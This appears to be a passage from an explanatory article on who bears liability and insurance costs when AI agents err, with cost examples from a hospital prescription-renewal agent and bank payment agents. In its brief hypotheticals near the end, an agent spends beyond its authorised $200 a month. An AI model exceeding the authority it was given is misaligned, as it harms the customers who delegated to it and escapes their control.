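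Insurers have reason to be cautious, because many customers may use the same model. If an insurer covers 100 hospitals, each with a 1% chance of a $2 million loss in a year, and the losses are independent, it can expect to pay for about one loss a year and will rarely pay for more than four. If the losses would instead come from one faulty update that hits all 100 hospitals together, the average yearly cost is still $2 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $200 million at once. It would need far more money in reserve and would charge higher premiums as a result.

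Others see a market in insuring AI. Doctronic's malpractice policy is one example, and the start-up AIUC audits agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for them. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that pays legal costs and damages when an AI system performs worse than it did when first assessed. Such a policy might cover the hospital if its agent's error rate rose from 1% to 3%, but not if the rate stayed at 1%, even though those errors could also injure someone.

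The hospital should ask its insurer, in writing, whether the policy covers a renewal that no person approved and injuries caused by a supplier's update. It should also ask whether many claims from one fault would count as a single loss, because the answer affects both the deductible and the limit.

### Where liability should fall

Making the affected person pay gives them a reason to be careful, but they can often do little to prevent the harm. A bank customer can choose a reputable agent and withdraw its access, but can't inspect or correct the model. A patient whose pharmacy files a renewal request may not know that an agent is involved. The banks' terms also reduce their incentive to stop payments that look wrong, although the bank may be the only party able to stop one in time.

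Making the provider liable gives it an incentive to fix faults, which it can do for every customer at once. Liability caps weaken this incentive. Suppose a $20,000 improvement would eliminate the 2% yearly chance of the hospital's $2 million loss. The improvement is worth $40,000 a year overall (0.02 × $2 million), but with liability capped at $300,000 it saves the provider only $6,000 a year (0.02 × $300,000), so the provider might not make it. A provider with ten such customers would save $60,000 a year and would probably make the improvement. Fear of losing customers also gives providers a reason to fix faults.

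However, the provider doesn't control everything. It can't know whether the hospital entered the right dose limits or gave a clinician time to read the alarms. If it had to pay for all harm, it might refuse to serve hospitals or charge them all more to cover the carelessness of a few. A small provider might go bankrupt, leaving the patient without compensation.

The hospital chooses the drugs, sets the checks and is the party the patient knows. It therefore makes sense to let patients claim from the hospital, and to let the hospital recover from the provider whatever share resulted from a fault in the model. The patient then doesn't have to work out which of several companies made the mistake. Shared liability leads to arguments between companies over how much each owes, and the hospital could still lose heavily if its contract caps the amount it can recover.

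It is harder to decide whether the hospital should pay only when it was at fault. If 1% of a group of renewals are wrong and the average loss per error is $600, an unreviewed agent causes an average of $6 of harm per renewal. Its fees add about $0.82 ($300,000 ÷ 365,000), for a total of $6.82. A clinician writing the renewal costs $6 in time, so clinicians would be cheaper overall if they made no errors.

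Under a fault-based rule, the hospital would probably still use the agent. A review would cost $6 and prevent only $4.80 of harm (0.8 × $6), so skipping it looks reasonable. The hospital then pays $0.82 and patients bear the other $6. Under strict liability, which requires payment regardless of fault, the hospital would pay the full $6.82, so it would leave the work to clinicians.

But clinicians do make errors. If those errors cause an average of $1 of harm per renewal, and patients can't recover it because nobody was negligent, the clinician's true cost is $7, slightly more than the agent's $6.82. Strict liability for the agent alone would still discourage the hospital from using it, because the hospital would pay $6.82 per renewal with the agent and only $6 with the clinician. The case for strict liability is therefore stronger where agents are clearly more dangerous than the people they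 replace, or where the injured person couldn't realistically prove fault. Where an agent is about as safe as a clinician, a stricter rule for the agent could slow adoption without making patients safer.

There is little evidence on how large these effects are. Colliander quotes Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, who doubts that the new terms will deter the keenest users of agents, and Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at Forrester, who says most people don't know what agents are. Making customers bear the loss could improve safety mainly if they read the terms and change their behaviour, and neither comment gives a reason to expect that.

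### What logs and tests change in a dispute

Good records can greatly reduce disputes over who did what. If the log shows that the agent received the correct kidney result and ignored it, the hospital has a claim against the provider, but it probably has none if its own record held another patient's result. Clifford Chance notes that many contracts give customers no right to the supplier's logs or to its help with an investigation, so the hospital should ask for both before signing.

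Tests mainly help to show reasonable care. If the hospital ran 3,000 representative cases without a violation, it can argue that it had good reason to trust the system. The patient's lawyer can reply that this result only ruled out violation rates above 0.1%, which would still allow 365 violations a year, so the hospital knew that some patients might be harmed. The tests would help even less against a claim that doesn't depend on fault, because they may show that a product is usually safe but not that it was safe in this patient's case.

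Records can also hurt the party that kept them. A log showing 15 blocked proposals in one day, with no response from staff, would be strong evidence of negligence. A hospital might want to record less for this reason, but a judge or jury may assume that missing evidence was unfavorable to it. In the EU, if a manufacturer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes the product was defective.

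Some disputes depend on facts that no log contains. The patient on dialysis might have needed it within months even on the right drug, so doctors would have to estimate how much sooner the agent's mistake made it necessary. In others, the liability rule limits how much the evidence helps. A customer may have a signed permission proving that the agent was allowed to spend only $200 a month, but under Wells Fargo's terms, the bank has no duty to check an agent's authority and the customer is liable when the agent exceeds it. Unless the law overrides those terms, the proof is useful mainly against the agent's provider.
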